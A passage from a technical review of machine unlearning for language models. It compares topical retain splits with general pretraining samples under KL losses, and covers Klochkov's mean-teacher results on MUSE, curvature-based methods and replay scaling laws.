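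### Successive requests

A developer can't always wait and handle requests together. Lee and colleagues give the example of one person who asks for deletion and another who asks 31 days later: the first deadline has passed before the second request arrives. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, write the full retain set after $t$ requests as

$$D_r^{(1:t)} = D\setminus\bigcup_{i=1}^{t}D_f^{(i)}$$

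where $D_f^{(i)}$ is the forget set of request $i$. The set shrinks with every request. A topical split for request $t$ has to match the new topic and also avoid everything in the earlier requests.

A retain split built for one request can be harmful when reused for a later one. Suppose the next request concerns *Divergent*, another dystopian series for teenagers. The *Hunger Games* split may well contain articles about *Divergent* because the two series are so similar. Reusing the split would train the model to keep what it now has to forget, and if the first run used cross-entropy, it may already have strengthened that knowledge. The same conflict arises in the ScienceQA experiment in *CURaTE*, where the model must forget biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn, and the retain set at each stage consists of the remaining topics. Methods with a retain loss therefore train the model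 to keep chemistry for two rounds and to forget it in the third.

Xu and colleagues test sequences of up to 300 unlearning requests. A developer who built a new retain split for each request would need 300 splits, and checking each one against every forget set so far would take 45,150 comparisons. One shared sample would need only 300 comparisons, one for each new forget set. Software can run either number quickly, but people could not carefully review the boundaries of 300 separate splits, especially on a legal deadline.

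Using a retain set at every stage does not guarantee a stable model either. *CURaTE* divided the TOFU forget authors into three successive requests and scored the answers about retained authors on a scale up to 1. The original model scored 0.973. Gradient difference, which uses retain data, fell to 0.424 after the first request and almost zero after the second. Gradient ascent without retain data fell more slowly, to 0.715 and then 0.320. NPO with a retain loss still scored 0.815 after the third request. These are single runs, but the forget loss evidently had a large effect on how much the retain data could protect.

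### General samples and synthetic splits

A general sample avoids most of this work. To make a model forget Harry Potter, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) paired 400 chunks of the novels with 400 paragraphs from C4, a public collection of web text. This required no fan wiki or topic matching. A developer could reuse the same paragraphs for the *Hunger Games* request and the next one, after scanning them for text that the model now has to forget. NPO with cross-entropy on the C4 paragraphs still lost more than 5% in accuracy on standard benchmarks. The experiment didn't include a topical split, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

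*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) also uses a substitute for a purpose-built retain split. For each request to forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare, it reuses about 50 question-answer pairs about other concepts from an existing dataset. This takes almost no effort, but the pairs do little to cover the concepts closest to each work.

Language models have also made topical splits much easier to write. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) generates textbook-style forget sets from just the name of a domain, and these worked as well as or better than expert-curated sets. The paper covers only forget data, but a developer could use a similar process for retain text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write their whole benchmark, including the retain data, and then checked the examples by hand. For TruthfulQA, *CURaTE* used GPT-4o to turn each forget question into a similar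 one with a different answer. For example, a question about EU countries with large oil reserves became one about EU countries known for wine.

Accuracy is harder to automate. When the forget questions concern people, *CURaTE* instructs GPT-4o not to use names, so that it doesn't invent facts about them. For the *Hunger Games*, this ban would rule out questions about Collins, the films' actors and the characters of *Divergent*, which is much of the knowledge a topical split is supposed to protect. Invented facts do less harm under a KL loss than under cross-entropy, which would train the model to repeat them. The developer could instead have a language model write questions from real articles, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-4, but would then again have to search for related text and filter out the plot.

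## Using a pretraining sample instead: the argument and its test on MUSE

In April 2025 Klochkov extended the reuse of general text by proposing to drop benchmark retain splits altogether. The experiments used both halves of MUSE, with a KL loss on OpenWebText in place of the benchmark's retain data.

A pretraining sample can be reused, which saves the work of curating a retain split for each unlearning request. It is also far larger than MUSE's splits. The KL loss can use the sample without modification because it doesn't need correct answers, only the original model's predictions, which can be computed on any text. Klochkov took the idea from semi-supervised learning, where a small labelled set supplies the main loss and a large unlabelled set regularizes the model. In unlearning, the forget set takes the place of the labelled set.

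Klochkov also argues that a KL loss on pretraining text protects general abilities better than one on a topical split. This argument depends on the shape of the loss near the original model.

### How the retain text shapes the penalty

Write $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ for the change in the weights. For each retain text the model computes a vector of logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities $p$. A small $\Delta$ changes the logits by roughly $\delta=J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is zero at $\delta=0$ and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero too. The first term that matters is therefore quadratic:

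$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top S\,\delta,\qquad S=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$$

The product $\delta^\top S\,\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising all the logits by the same amount costs nothing, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. Averaging over the retain data gives

$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,\qquad H=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}J(x)^\top S(x)\,J(x)$$

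The matrix $H$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the curvature of the loss along them. If a change to the weights has components $a_i$ along these directions, we measure how much it disturbs the predictions on the retain text by $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i a_i^2$. A move along a high-curvature direction therefore disturbs these predictions a lot, while one along a direction with $\lambda_i\approx 0$ hardly affects them.

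Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), whose method *CurvDelta* restricts updates to low-curvature directions, prove that $H$ is the exact second derivative of the KL loss at $\theta_0$. The full formula also has a term for the network's own curvature, but that term is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero at $\theta_0$. The result therefore holds even if the original model had not finished training.

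Near the original model, the retain text therefore affects the penalty only through $H$. Harry Potter wiki pages may be a poor guide to which weight changes damage the model's French or programming. Web text covers far more of what a model does. Klochkov also cites a 2019 finding by Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao that the highest-curvature directions of $H$ align with those of the ordinary training loss. If $H$ is computed on pretraining text, avoiding those directions should therefore keep the pretraining loss from rising much.

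*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) shows the kind of damage that a topical split can miss. The researchers used NPO to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget 10% of the TOFU authors, with the other authors as retain data. They then checked tokens from the forget set in 100 WikiText passages, where those tokens have nothing to do with the TOFU authors. After NPO, the tokens' probability was on average 0.12 lower than in a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. Some tokens that the comparison model predicted almost with certainty had a probability of nearly zero. The paper's own method also used the TOFU retain data and showed no such bias, so the forget loss must be part of the cause.

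### From the penalty to the update

Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss. A small change $\Delta$ alters that loss by $g^\top\Delta$ and costs $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ on the retain text. Minimising a weighted sum of the two,

$$g^\top\Delta+\frac{1}{2c}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

gives $\Delta=-c\,H^{-1}g$, where $c$ sets the size of the step. Ordinary gradient descent would move along $-g$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the step where the retain text is sensitive and leaves it large elsewhere. Statisticians know this as natural gradient descent.

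A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose that $H=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ on general text, so general ability depends heavily on the first weight and little on the second. Suppose also that $g=(1,1)$, so lowering either weight helps forgetting equally. For knowledge on the same topic as the forget set, let $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, so this knowledge depends mostly on the second weight. The table shows how much each step lowers each weight.

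| Step | Forgetting progress | Cost to general ability | Cost to topical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient: (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Preconditioned on general text: (0.001, 0.1) | 0.101 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| The same direction, scaled to equal progress: (0.002, 0.198) | 0.2 | 0.020 | 1.96 |
| Preconditioned on topical text: (0.1, 0.001) | 0.101 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The plain step does $\tfrac12(100\times0.1^2+1\times0.1^2)=0.505$ of damage on general text. The preconditioned step does a hundredth of that damage and makes about half the progress. When scaled up to make the same progress, it still does only 1/25 as much damage to general ability as the plain step.

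But this step does 0.5 of damage to topical knowledge, about as much as the plain step did, and at equal progress the damage is almost four times greater. A general sample can therefore make the damage to neighbouring knowledge worse, by pushing the update towards the weights that such knowledge depends on. Preconditioning on topical text can instead push the update towards the weights that general knowledge depends on.

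The example is extreme because every direction matters to one kind of knowledge or the other. A real model has billions of weights, and many directions may matter to neither. The argument for a general sample works best if topical knowledge depends on the same high-curvature directions as general text, or if the forget loss can fall without moving the weights along the directions that topical knowledge depends on. We can't determine mathematically whether either condition holds.

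### How the mean teacher avoids computing $H$

For a language model, $H$ has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Klochkov approximates the natural gradient with the mean teacher, an algorithm from 2017 that keeps two copies of the model. One is the model in training, $\theta_t$, and the other is a reference, $\theta'_t$, that slowly follows it:

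$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[w\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\theta_t,\theta'_t)\big]$$

$$\theta'_{t+1}=(1-\eta\kappa)\,\theta'_t+\eta\kappa\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w$ is a small weight on the forget loss, and $\kappa$ is the speed at which the reference follows the model. The forget loss pulls the model away from the reference, and the KL loss pulls it back with a force of about $H(\theta_t-\theta'_t)$. The two forces balance when $w\,g+H(\theta_t-\theta'_t)=0$, which puts the model at $\theta'_t-w\,H^{-1}g$. The reference then moves a little towards the model, which shifts the balance point, so both the model and the reference drift along $-H^{-1}g$ without the algorithm ever computing $H$.

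Klochkov proves that for small $w$ and $\eta$ the path stays within a distance of order $w\log(1/w)$ of a natural-gradient path. The proof replaces $H$ with $H+\bar\lambda I$, where the added term, called damping, keeps the inverse stable. With Klochkov's settings and a typical momentum of 0.9, $\bar\lambda$ is about 1.5. In the two-weight example, this would move the natural-gradient step from (0.001, 0.1) to about (0.0025, 0.1) and barely change its effect on the retain loss. But in a real model, the algorithm scales the gradient about equally in all directions with curvature far below 1.5, so its advantage over plain gradient descent depends on how many directions have curvature above that level. The proof also assumes gradients over the whole dataset, while the experiments used batches of 40 sequences.

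The choice of retain text also matters without a mean teacher. Ordinary unlearning with a KL loss keeps the reference fixed at $\theta_0$, and for small changes the minimum of its objective also lies along $-H^{-1}g$. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, may take a less direct path to that minimum, particularly at the start, when the gradient of the KL loss is zero. Klochkov therefore also ran standard methods using AdamW, with OpenWebText as the retain text.

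### Results on MUSE

With gradient ascent or NPO as the forget loss, the mean teacher could hardly move from its starting point. The model had memorised the forget text, and the gradient of $\log p$ shrinks towards zero as the probability $p$ of the correct token approaches 1. Klochkov replaced these losses with negative log-unlikelihood (NLUL), $-\log(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $p$, so it is large on memorised text and shrinks towards zero as the text is forgotten.

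The mean-teacher runs used either the KL loss or a quadratic version, which replaces the divergence with an expression of the form $\delta^\top S\,\delta$. Another forget loss, the "incompetent teacher", trains the model to imitate the much smaller TinyLlama on the forget text. In the table, verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a forget passage matches the original, on a scale up to 100. MMLU scores come from a subset of about 1,500 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Each row averages three runs, except those for the original and retrained models.

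| MUSE half | Method | Verbatim recall | Forget questions | Retain questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original model | 56.3 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| News | Retrained model | 21.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | – |
| News | Mean teacher, KL | 14.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
| News | Mean teacher, quadratic | 8.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
| News | AdamW, NPO | 0.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| News | AdamW, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 38.0 |
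| News | AdamW, NLUL | 2.9 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 39.6 |
| News | AdamW, incompetent teacher | 21.3 | 64.4 | 52.7 | 40.5 |
| News | Mean teacher, quadratic, longer run | 8.5 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 19.5 |
| Books | Original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | 26.3 |
| Books | Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | – |
| Books | Mean teacher, KL | 1.5 | 22.0 | 59.1 | 26.6 |
| Books | Mean teacher, quadratic | 8.8 | 17.5 | 43.0 | 25.6 |
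| Books | AdamW, NPO | 0.0 | 17.7 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

On News, the retain score fell from 55.2 to between 49.9 and 52.7, a loss of 2.5 to 5.3 points. OpenWebText is older than the BBC articles behind the retain questions, so it contains no examples about them, yet the models kept most of their knowledge of these articles. This is the best evidence in the paper that a general sample can protect topical knowledge.

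However, most of these models had lost the wording of the articles but kept many of the facts. The retrained model scored 33.1 on the forget questions, while all but one of the runs of normal length stayed above 50. The run with the incompetent teacher scored no lower on these questions than the original model. It shares the highest retain score, which is easier to keep high when the model changes so little.

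On Books, all three methods pushed factual recall below the retrained model's level, and the retain score fell more. It dropped 8 points with the mean teacher and ordinary KL, 24 with the quadratic version and 30 with NPO. None of this loss is justified by MUSE's standard, since the retrained model scored 74.5 on the same questions.

We would expect this from the two-weight example if knowledge of the wiki and knowledge of the novels depend on the same weights. But Klochkov also doubled the weight on the forget loss for Books, from 0.05 to 0.1, and the mean teacher ran for 13 to 15 epochs on Books, compared with four on News. MMLU doesn't help us judge general damage on Books, because the original model already scored 26.3%, barely above chance.

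### A high retain score and a broken model

The last News row comes from a run that Klochkov continued until the model did no better on the forget questions than the retrained model. This run is the best of the News runs by MUSE's measures of memorisation and retention. The model lost most of its verbatim recall and factual knowledge of the forget set and kept a retain score of 51.3. But its MMLU score fell from 40.0% to 19.5%, which is worse than guessing.

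When this model was asked which three German nuclear plants had gone offline one Saturday night, its output contained Neckarwestheim and a few nonsense words. The original answer listed Neckarwestheim, Isar 2 and Emsland.

This result fits poorly with Klochkov's argument that general text protects general ability. The model in this run kept its knowledge of particular news articles but scored below chance on MMLU, a general test. One possible reason is MMLU's multiple-choice format, which is rare on web pages. The low score suggests that the model had trouble selecting an option at all, in addition to whatever knowledge it lost. A general sample can cover many subjects without covering every format in which people use a model.

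The quadratic formula may also be at fault. It agrees with KL for small changes, up to a constant factor, but Klochkov computes $S$ from the current model's predictions, and $S$ shrinks to zero as those predictions become certain. Suppose the original model gives two tokens equal probability, and training raises one logit by 10, making the model almost certain of that token. The KL divergence is then about 0.69, close to its maximum in this case, but the quadratic formula gives only 0.005. A large, confident error can therefore receive almost no penalty. The mean teacher with ordinary KL used the same web text and kept its MMLU score at 39.0%, which fits this explanation, although it also forgot far fewer facts.

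Klochkov then fine-tuned a related model on Magpie, a set of chat conversations that is unlikely to contain any of the news articles. The scores before and after were:

| Measure | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Forget questions | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Retain questions | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| MMLU | 33.2 | 40.8 |

MMLU recovered fully and most of the forgotten knowledge came back, but verbatim recall hardly changed. The chat data could not have taught the model these facts, so the weights must still have held them. Klochkov labels this model as the longer run, but its scores before fine-tuning are much closer to the shorter quadratic run's. A model with an MMLU score of 19.5% might not recover as completely.

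Other experiments also found that unrelated training brings knowledge back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned MUSE models after unlearning with NPO. One model scored 64.96 for knowledge of the forget data after training on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. That is as high as the original models scored on either half of MUSE. The paper's own method, which adds a penalty during unlearning to make the result withstand later fine-tuning, held the score to 48.68 under the same condition.

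These findings weaken one possible advantage of general text, the safety from relearning that the results in *BLUR* might suggest, because even distant text is evidently not always harmless. Still, a KL loss may carry less risk than this fine-tuning did, because it trains the model only to keep its original predictions on the retain text, whereas the fine-tuning trained it to produce new text.

### Comparison with MUSE's own baselines

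The comparison relies on the scores that Lee and colleagues published with MUSE, since Klochkov did not run any method with the benchmark's retain splits. Three of Klochkov's runs have a direct counterpart in the published results, with the same forget loss and a KL retain loss.

| MUSE half | Forget loss | Retain data | Verbatim recall | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
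| News | Gradient ascent | MUSE split | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| News | Gradient ascent | OpenWebText | 0.0 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| News | NPO | MUSE split | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| News | NPO | OpenWebText | 0.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| Books | NPO | MUSE split | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Books | NPO | OpenWebText | 0.0 | 17.7 | 37.2 |

On News, OpenWebText looks better. Models that used it as the retain set lost all of the wording and about as many facts as those that used the MUSE split, and they scored five or six points higher on the retain questions. This is surprising because the MUSE split comes from the same collection of articles as those questions. On Books, the model that used MUSE's wiki text scored seven points higher, though it also retained more of the novels. Klochkov concludes that the baselines improve with pretraining data, but the pair of runs on Books doesn't support that.

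The mean teacher scored 59.1 on Books, higher than all four of Lee and colleagues' runs with a retain loss, which scored between 10.7 and 44.6. But the mean teacher changes the forget loss and the optimiser as well as the retain data, so the improvement could come from any of them.

Even the matched pairs differ in their stopping rules as well as their retain data. Lee and colleagues' rule depends on the retrained model's retain score. On Books the original model already scores below it, at 66.9 against 74.5, so training ends after one epoch unless unlearning raises the score. Klochkov stops when verbatim recall falls to the retrained model's level, which took NPO two epochs of 100 updates on News and three on Books. This rule explains why Klochkov's models have so little verbatim recall left. It should also have given them more opportunity to lose retained knowledge, which makes their higher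 retain scores on News more impressive.

The forget sets probably differed too. Klochkov describes the News forget set as 3.3 million tokens and counts 100 updates of 40 sequences as roughly one pass through it. Both details match the enlarged version of the set, whereas Lee and colleagues used 0.8 million tokens in their main experiment. They found that retain scores fall as the forget set grows, so Klochkov seems to have attempted the harder task.

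The loss weighting, however, may account for some of the five-point gain. Klochkov multiplied the forget loss by 0.05 on News, which makes the retain loss dominate and would help preserve knowledge whatever retain text was used. A topical split with the same weighting might have done as well or better, so these runs don't show how much of the gain is due to OpenWebText.

The same problem affects the test of successive requests. Klochkov split the large News forget set into four parts and removed them one after another, using OpenWebText throughout. Both NPO and the quadratic mean teacher preserved the retain score well, while Lee and colleagues' models had deteriorated badly. Klochkov takes this as further evidence for a large pretraining sample. But Lee and colleagues had not stated a stopping rule for this test, so Klochkov had to choose one.

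We can't settle the question with MMLU either, because Lee and colleagues did not measure it, and Jin and colleagues' results show that MMLU scores can stay almost stable even without retain data.

MUSE may be too coarse to detect a difference of five points. Scholten and colleagues ran a small pilot on News but decided not to draw conclusions from it because the questions cover so little of the text. They kept only sentences that shared words with the benchmark's answers, which left 454 forget sentences and 1,714 retain sentences. Damage to the model's knowledge of anything else in the articles would not affect the scores.

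A fair test would train the same model twice with the same forget loss, weights and stopping rule, using MUSE's retain split in one run and OpenWebText in the other. This would take little more work than the experiments Klochkov already ran. The test should also compare retain scores at equal levels of factual forgetting, since a model that forgets less will usually retain more.

### Later tests of the same idea

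Later research has tested the mechanism more thoroughly than the choice of retain data. Xiao and colleagues estimated $H$ once, before training, and then allowed only updates in low-curvature directions. To make this computationally feasible, they used K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each weight matrix with two much smaller matrices. On TOFU, training in low-curvature directions produced stronger forgetting and kept the model's utility. Training in the same number of random or high-curvature directions reduced utility at the highest learning rate and still produced less forgetting.

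The actual KL on retain data was larger than the quadratic approximation predicted, because full training moves the model well away from $\theta_0$. But predicted and actual values rose and fell together as the settings changed, so the approximation is better for judging which of two updates is safer than for estimating how much damage either will do.

That TOFU experiment computed the curvature from the benchmark's own retain data. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues computed it from 256 samples of general web text and trained the small model Gemma 3 1B on mathematics. The model's average score on three tests of general knowledge fell from 24.2% to 18.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 22.9% with restricted fine-tuning, and the two methods improved its mathematics by almost the same amount. Curvature computed from general text can therefore show which directions matter to general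 knowledge, at least when the model is learning something new.

Xiao and colleagues ran their method on MUSE-Books too, with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO:

| Update | Verbatim recall | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 46.6 | 69.1 |
| Retrained model | 14.2 | 29.5 | 68.6 |
| Unrestricted | 23.3 | 27.6 | 46.8 |
| Low-curvature gradients (*CrispEdit*) | 14.3 | 29.2 | 53.8 |
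| Low-curvature weight changes | 11.6 | 32.1 | 55.8 |

The fourth row uses the method from *CrispEdit* (2026), which was designed for editing individual facts and restricts the gradients to low-curvature directions. Xiao and colleagues apply the restriction to the total weight change instead, because an optimiser such as AdamW rescales each gradient and can move the model out of the permitted directions. Both restrictions preserved more of the wiki knowledge than unrestricted training did, but both models still lost more than 13 points. The experiment compares kinds of update, not sources of retain text.

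The table also shows that comparing MUSE scores across papers is risky. For the original Books model, Lee and colleagues reported 59.4 on the forget questions, while Xiao and colleagues reported 46.6. For the retrained model, they reported 74.5 and 68.6 respectively on the retain questions. These gaps are as large as the differences between retain sets that the comparison is meant to detect. Klochkov's figures for the reference models agree closely with Lee and colleagues', so this problem does not affect the comparison above.

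McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, take the step $-H^{-1}g$ directly, again with K-FAC or a refinement of it. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B with four such steps and hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with four more. They computed the curvature from WikiText for the biology steps and added computer-security text for the cybersecurity steps. They then measured how much the model's predictions had changed on 30,000 everyday instructions not used in the unlearning. The average KL divergence per token was 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for another method, ELM, at similar levels of forgetting.

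The remaining damage was greatest on text about cell biology, virology and genetics, where the model sometimes produced gibberish. This matches the two-weight example, where curvature from general text protects general ability but not knowledge close to the forget set. But RMU had a similar tail of badly damaged answers, so the Gauss-Newton step may not be the cause. Some change in virology is also intended.

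The two-weight example is limited because it uses a diagonal matrix, which treats each weight separately. When McKinney and colleagues approximated $H$ this way in tests on TOFU, forgetting damaged retained behaviour much more than it did with K-FAC, which accounts for how weights act together.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) supports the idea that a model can lose memorised text without losing general skill. Pruning weights according to curvature, without training examples of the text to be removed, reduced recitation of memorised passages. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, the same kind of edit raised accuracy on new images from 67% to 71.7%. But reciting a passage is different from knowing the facts in it, and Klochkov's models also lost the wording of the news articles far more readily than the content.

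*CLUE* (2025) varied the retain data in an experiment on WMDP's cybersecurity half. Its method first locates the parts of the network responsible for forgetting and retaining. As expected, the unlearned model did best on MMLU when MMLU questions served as a general retain set. The alternative retain set combined one to ten task-specific datasets. The model's general utility matched the level reached with MMLU at seven datasets and then passed it. Variety within the retain data seems to have mattered more than whether the source was general. But the experiment included neither ordinary web text nor a split matched to the forget topic, so it doesn't show which of those Klochkov should have used on MUSE.

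## How much general text is needed and how closely it must match the training data

A general pretraining sample is a small set of texts that stands in for the full retain set, which is far too large to run through the model at every update. The sample can be too small, differ too much from the training data, or contain material that the model has to forget.

A fairly small sample of general text can be enough. Take a fixed change to the weights, and let $k(x)$ be the KL divergence it causes on text $x$. The average of $k$ over $n$ randomly chosen texts estimates its average over the whole corpus, with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $k$ across texts. If $\sigma$ is as large as the corpus average, the standard error is about 20% of that average with 25 texts and 4.5% with 500, regardless of how many weights the model has.

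But the change to the model isn't fixed during training. Each update lowers the total loss, so training favours changes that don't show up in the loss on the sampled texts, and a small sample allows more of them. Only experiments can show how much this matters.

### Cutting the sample

*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of WikiText used while making Zephyr-7B forget WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Its method moves the activations on hazardous text towards those on ordinary text, with a retain loss on WikiText activations. The paper cut the retain set from 500 passages to 25 but kept the total number of presentations the same, so the model saw each passage 20 times as often. The last two columns below show MMLU scores when the question contains a term from the forget topic and when it follows a WMDP question.

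| WikiText passages | MMLU | With a forget-topic term | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 |

With 25 passages, the model scored about half a point lower on MMLU than with 500. Without any retain loss, it scored about 29 points lower still, at 26.8%, which is close to guessing. The dip at 250 passages is hard to explain, because the standard set-up had an error margin of only 0.06 points over ten random seeds and the 250 passages include all of the smaller sets.

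The comparison doesn't include scores on the hazardous questions, so we can't tell whether some of the models trained on fewer passages simply forgot less. The last column gives some reason to suspect they did. When Ling and colleagues weakened the forget loss in a separate test, the score after a WMDP question rose from 44.6% to 53.9%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 30.6% to 49.7%.

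*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* found a clearer lower limit on the amount of general text needed. Its method adds a small matrix after selected layers and limits the matrix's changes to activation directions that the retain text hardly uses. On the TOFU task of forgetting 1% of the authors, moderately reducing the number of WikiText samples made little difference. When few samples remained, the model's utility and its answers about retained authors got worse, while forgetting stayed about the same.

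This is because the method collects the activations for all retain tokens in a matrix $H_R$ and treats an eigenvector of $H_RH_R^\top$ as free to change if its eigenvalue is below a threshold. A sample of $n$ tokens can span at most $n$ directions. If the sample has fewer tokens than the activations have dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero, and the method treats those directions as free even though other text depends on them. $H_RH_R^\top$ is also a sum over tokens, so removing tokens shrinks its eigenvalues and a fixed threshold frees more directions. An ordinary retain loss requires less of the sample, because the loss on the sample only has to be sensitive to the changes that the forget loss causes.

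### Evidence from replay

Researchers have studied a similar problem for longer in fine-tuning, where a model that learns new material tends to lose old abilities. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much old data is needed. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, from mathematics problems to emails, with pretraining text making up 0 to 5% of the mixture. Their rule of thumb is that 1% pretraining text is enough to prevent most forgetting.

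They fitted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, $L_{\text{pt}}$, with the formula

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the share of pretraining text. The other constants depend on the kind of text. $B$ shows how strongly replay helps, and it was about 9,100 for mathematics problems but only 287 for Wikipedia. With $p=0.01$, the middle term shrinks by a factor of about 28 for mathematics and only about 2 for Wikipedia. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining data, so fine-tuning on it caused less forgetting in the first place.

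One percent is also a small absolute amount. In one run the model reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 updates, each with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. By then it had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues also limited the supply of pretraining text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million distinct tokens, using their smallest model and scientific papers. A very small supply was enough for short runs, but in long runs the model saw the same few texts so often that it began to memorise them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

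This fits the result with 25 WikiText passages, since *RA²* trains for only a few minutes. It also suggests that unlearning rarely suffers from too little exposure to retain text. Developers often draw one retain text for every forget text, which is fifty times the 1% share. In a long training run, too little variety is a more likely problem, and a large sample easily solves it. The OpenWebText collection that Klochkov used has under a billion tokens, and the runs needed only a fraction of them.

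The 1% figure doesn't carry over to unlearning. Fine-tuning harms old abilities as a side effect, whereas gradient ascent is meant to make predictions worse and can ruin a model even when half of the training text is retain data. The figure also describes average loss on web text, which is a poor measure of whether a model remembers particular facts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) tested factual knowledge using biographies and found that 10% replay data preserved a substantial amount of what the model had learned earlier. But one of its two methods for choosing replay data included a biography of every person, so the model could train on the facts again directly.

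More replay does not necessarily slow learning of the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replaying generic web text made fine-tuning up to 1.87 times as data-efficient in models with 150 million weights. In unlearning, however, MUSE showed that a retain loss can also preserve some of what the model is supposed to forget.

### Why preventing drift may take less data than teaching

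Training data must contain a fact for a model to learn it, but retain text only needs to produce a higher loss when unlearning damages the model. A passage about cooking can do this for damage to grammar, spelling and much of ordinary reasoning, because nearly all text depends on them. Its loss is unlikely to rise when the model forgets a particular date or name. A small general sample should therefore protect widely used skills much better than isolated facts.

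The KL loss also provides more information per token than cross-entropy. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the two losses have the same average gradient on text the original model generated. But the cross-entropy gradient is noisier because it depends on the one token that was sampled.

Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, which left it so little spare capacity that it could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, however strong the KL penalty. This limit should seldom matter in unlearning, which requires a model to store less.

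### Substitutes for an unpublished corpus

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the pretraining data. Anyone else who wants to unlearn something from such a model has to use a public corpus as a substitute, and its mixture of sources will differ from the original.

Marek and colleagues tested such a substitute while teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They used the open training data of another model, OLMo 3, in place of Llama's unpublished corpus. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of science and general knowledge. A KL loss on the substitute text almost eliminated the forgetting, but cross-entropy on it caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no retain data.

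Their explanation is that cross-entropy makes the model learn a second new corpus besides the Verilog, while KL only trains it to keep its old predictions. If this also holds for unlearning, the choice of loss matters more than finding a close match to the original corpus. The same effect may help explain why NPO with cross-entropy on C4 paragraphs lost accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Marek and colleagues also had the model write its own retain text. They gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. With a KL loss, this generated text worked as well as the OLMo text.

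Substitute retain data can still fail if it covers the wrong subjects. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, made Llama-2-7B forget school questions on four natural sciences, one after another, while keeping language science and social science. In their main experiment, the retain data covered both subjects. In the substitute test, they used retain data from one and tested on the other. The score is the accuracy kept on retain questions minus the accuracy left on forget questions, each scaled so that guessing counts as 0 and the original model as 1.

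| Method, after four requests | Both subjects as retain data | Language science only | Social science only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.387 | 0.213 | 0.237 |
| NPO | 0.172 | 0.378 | 0.314 |
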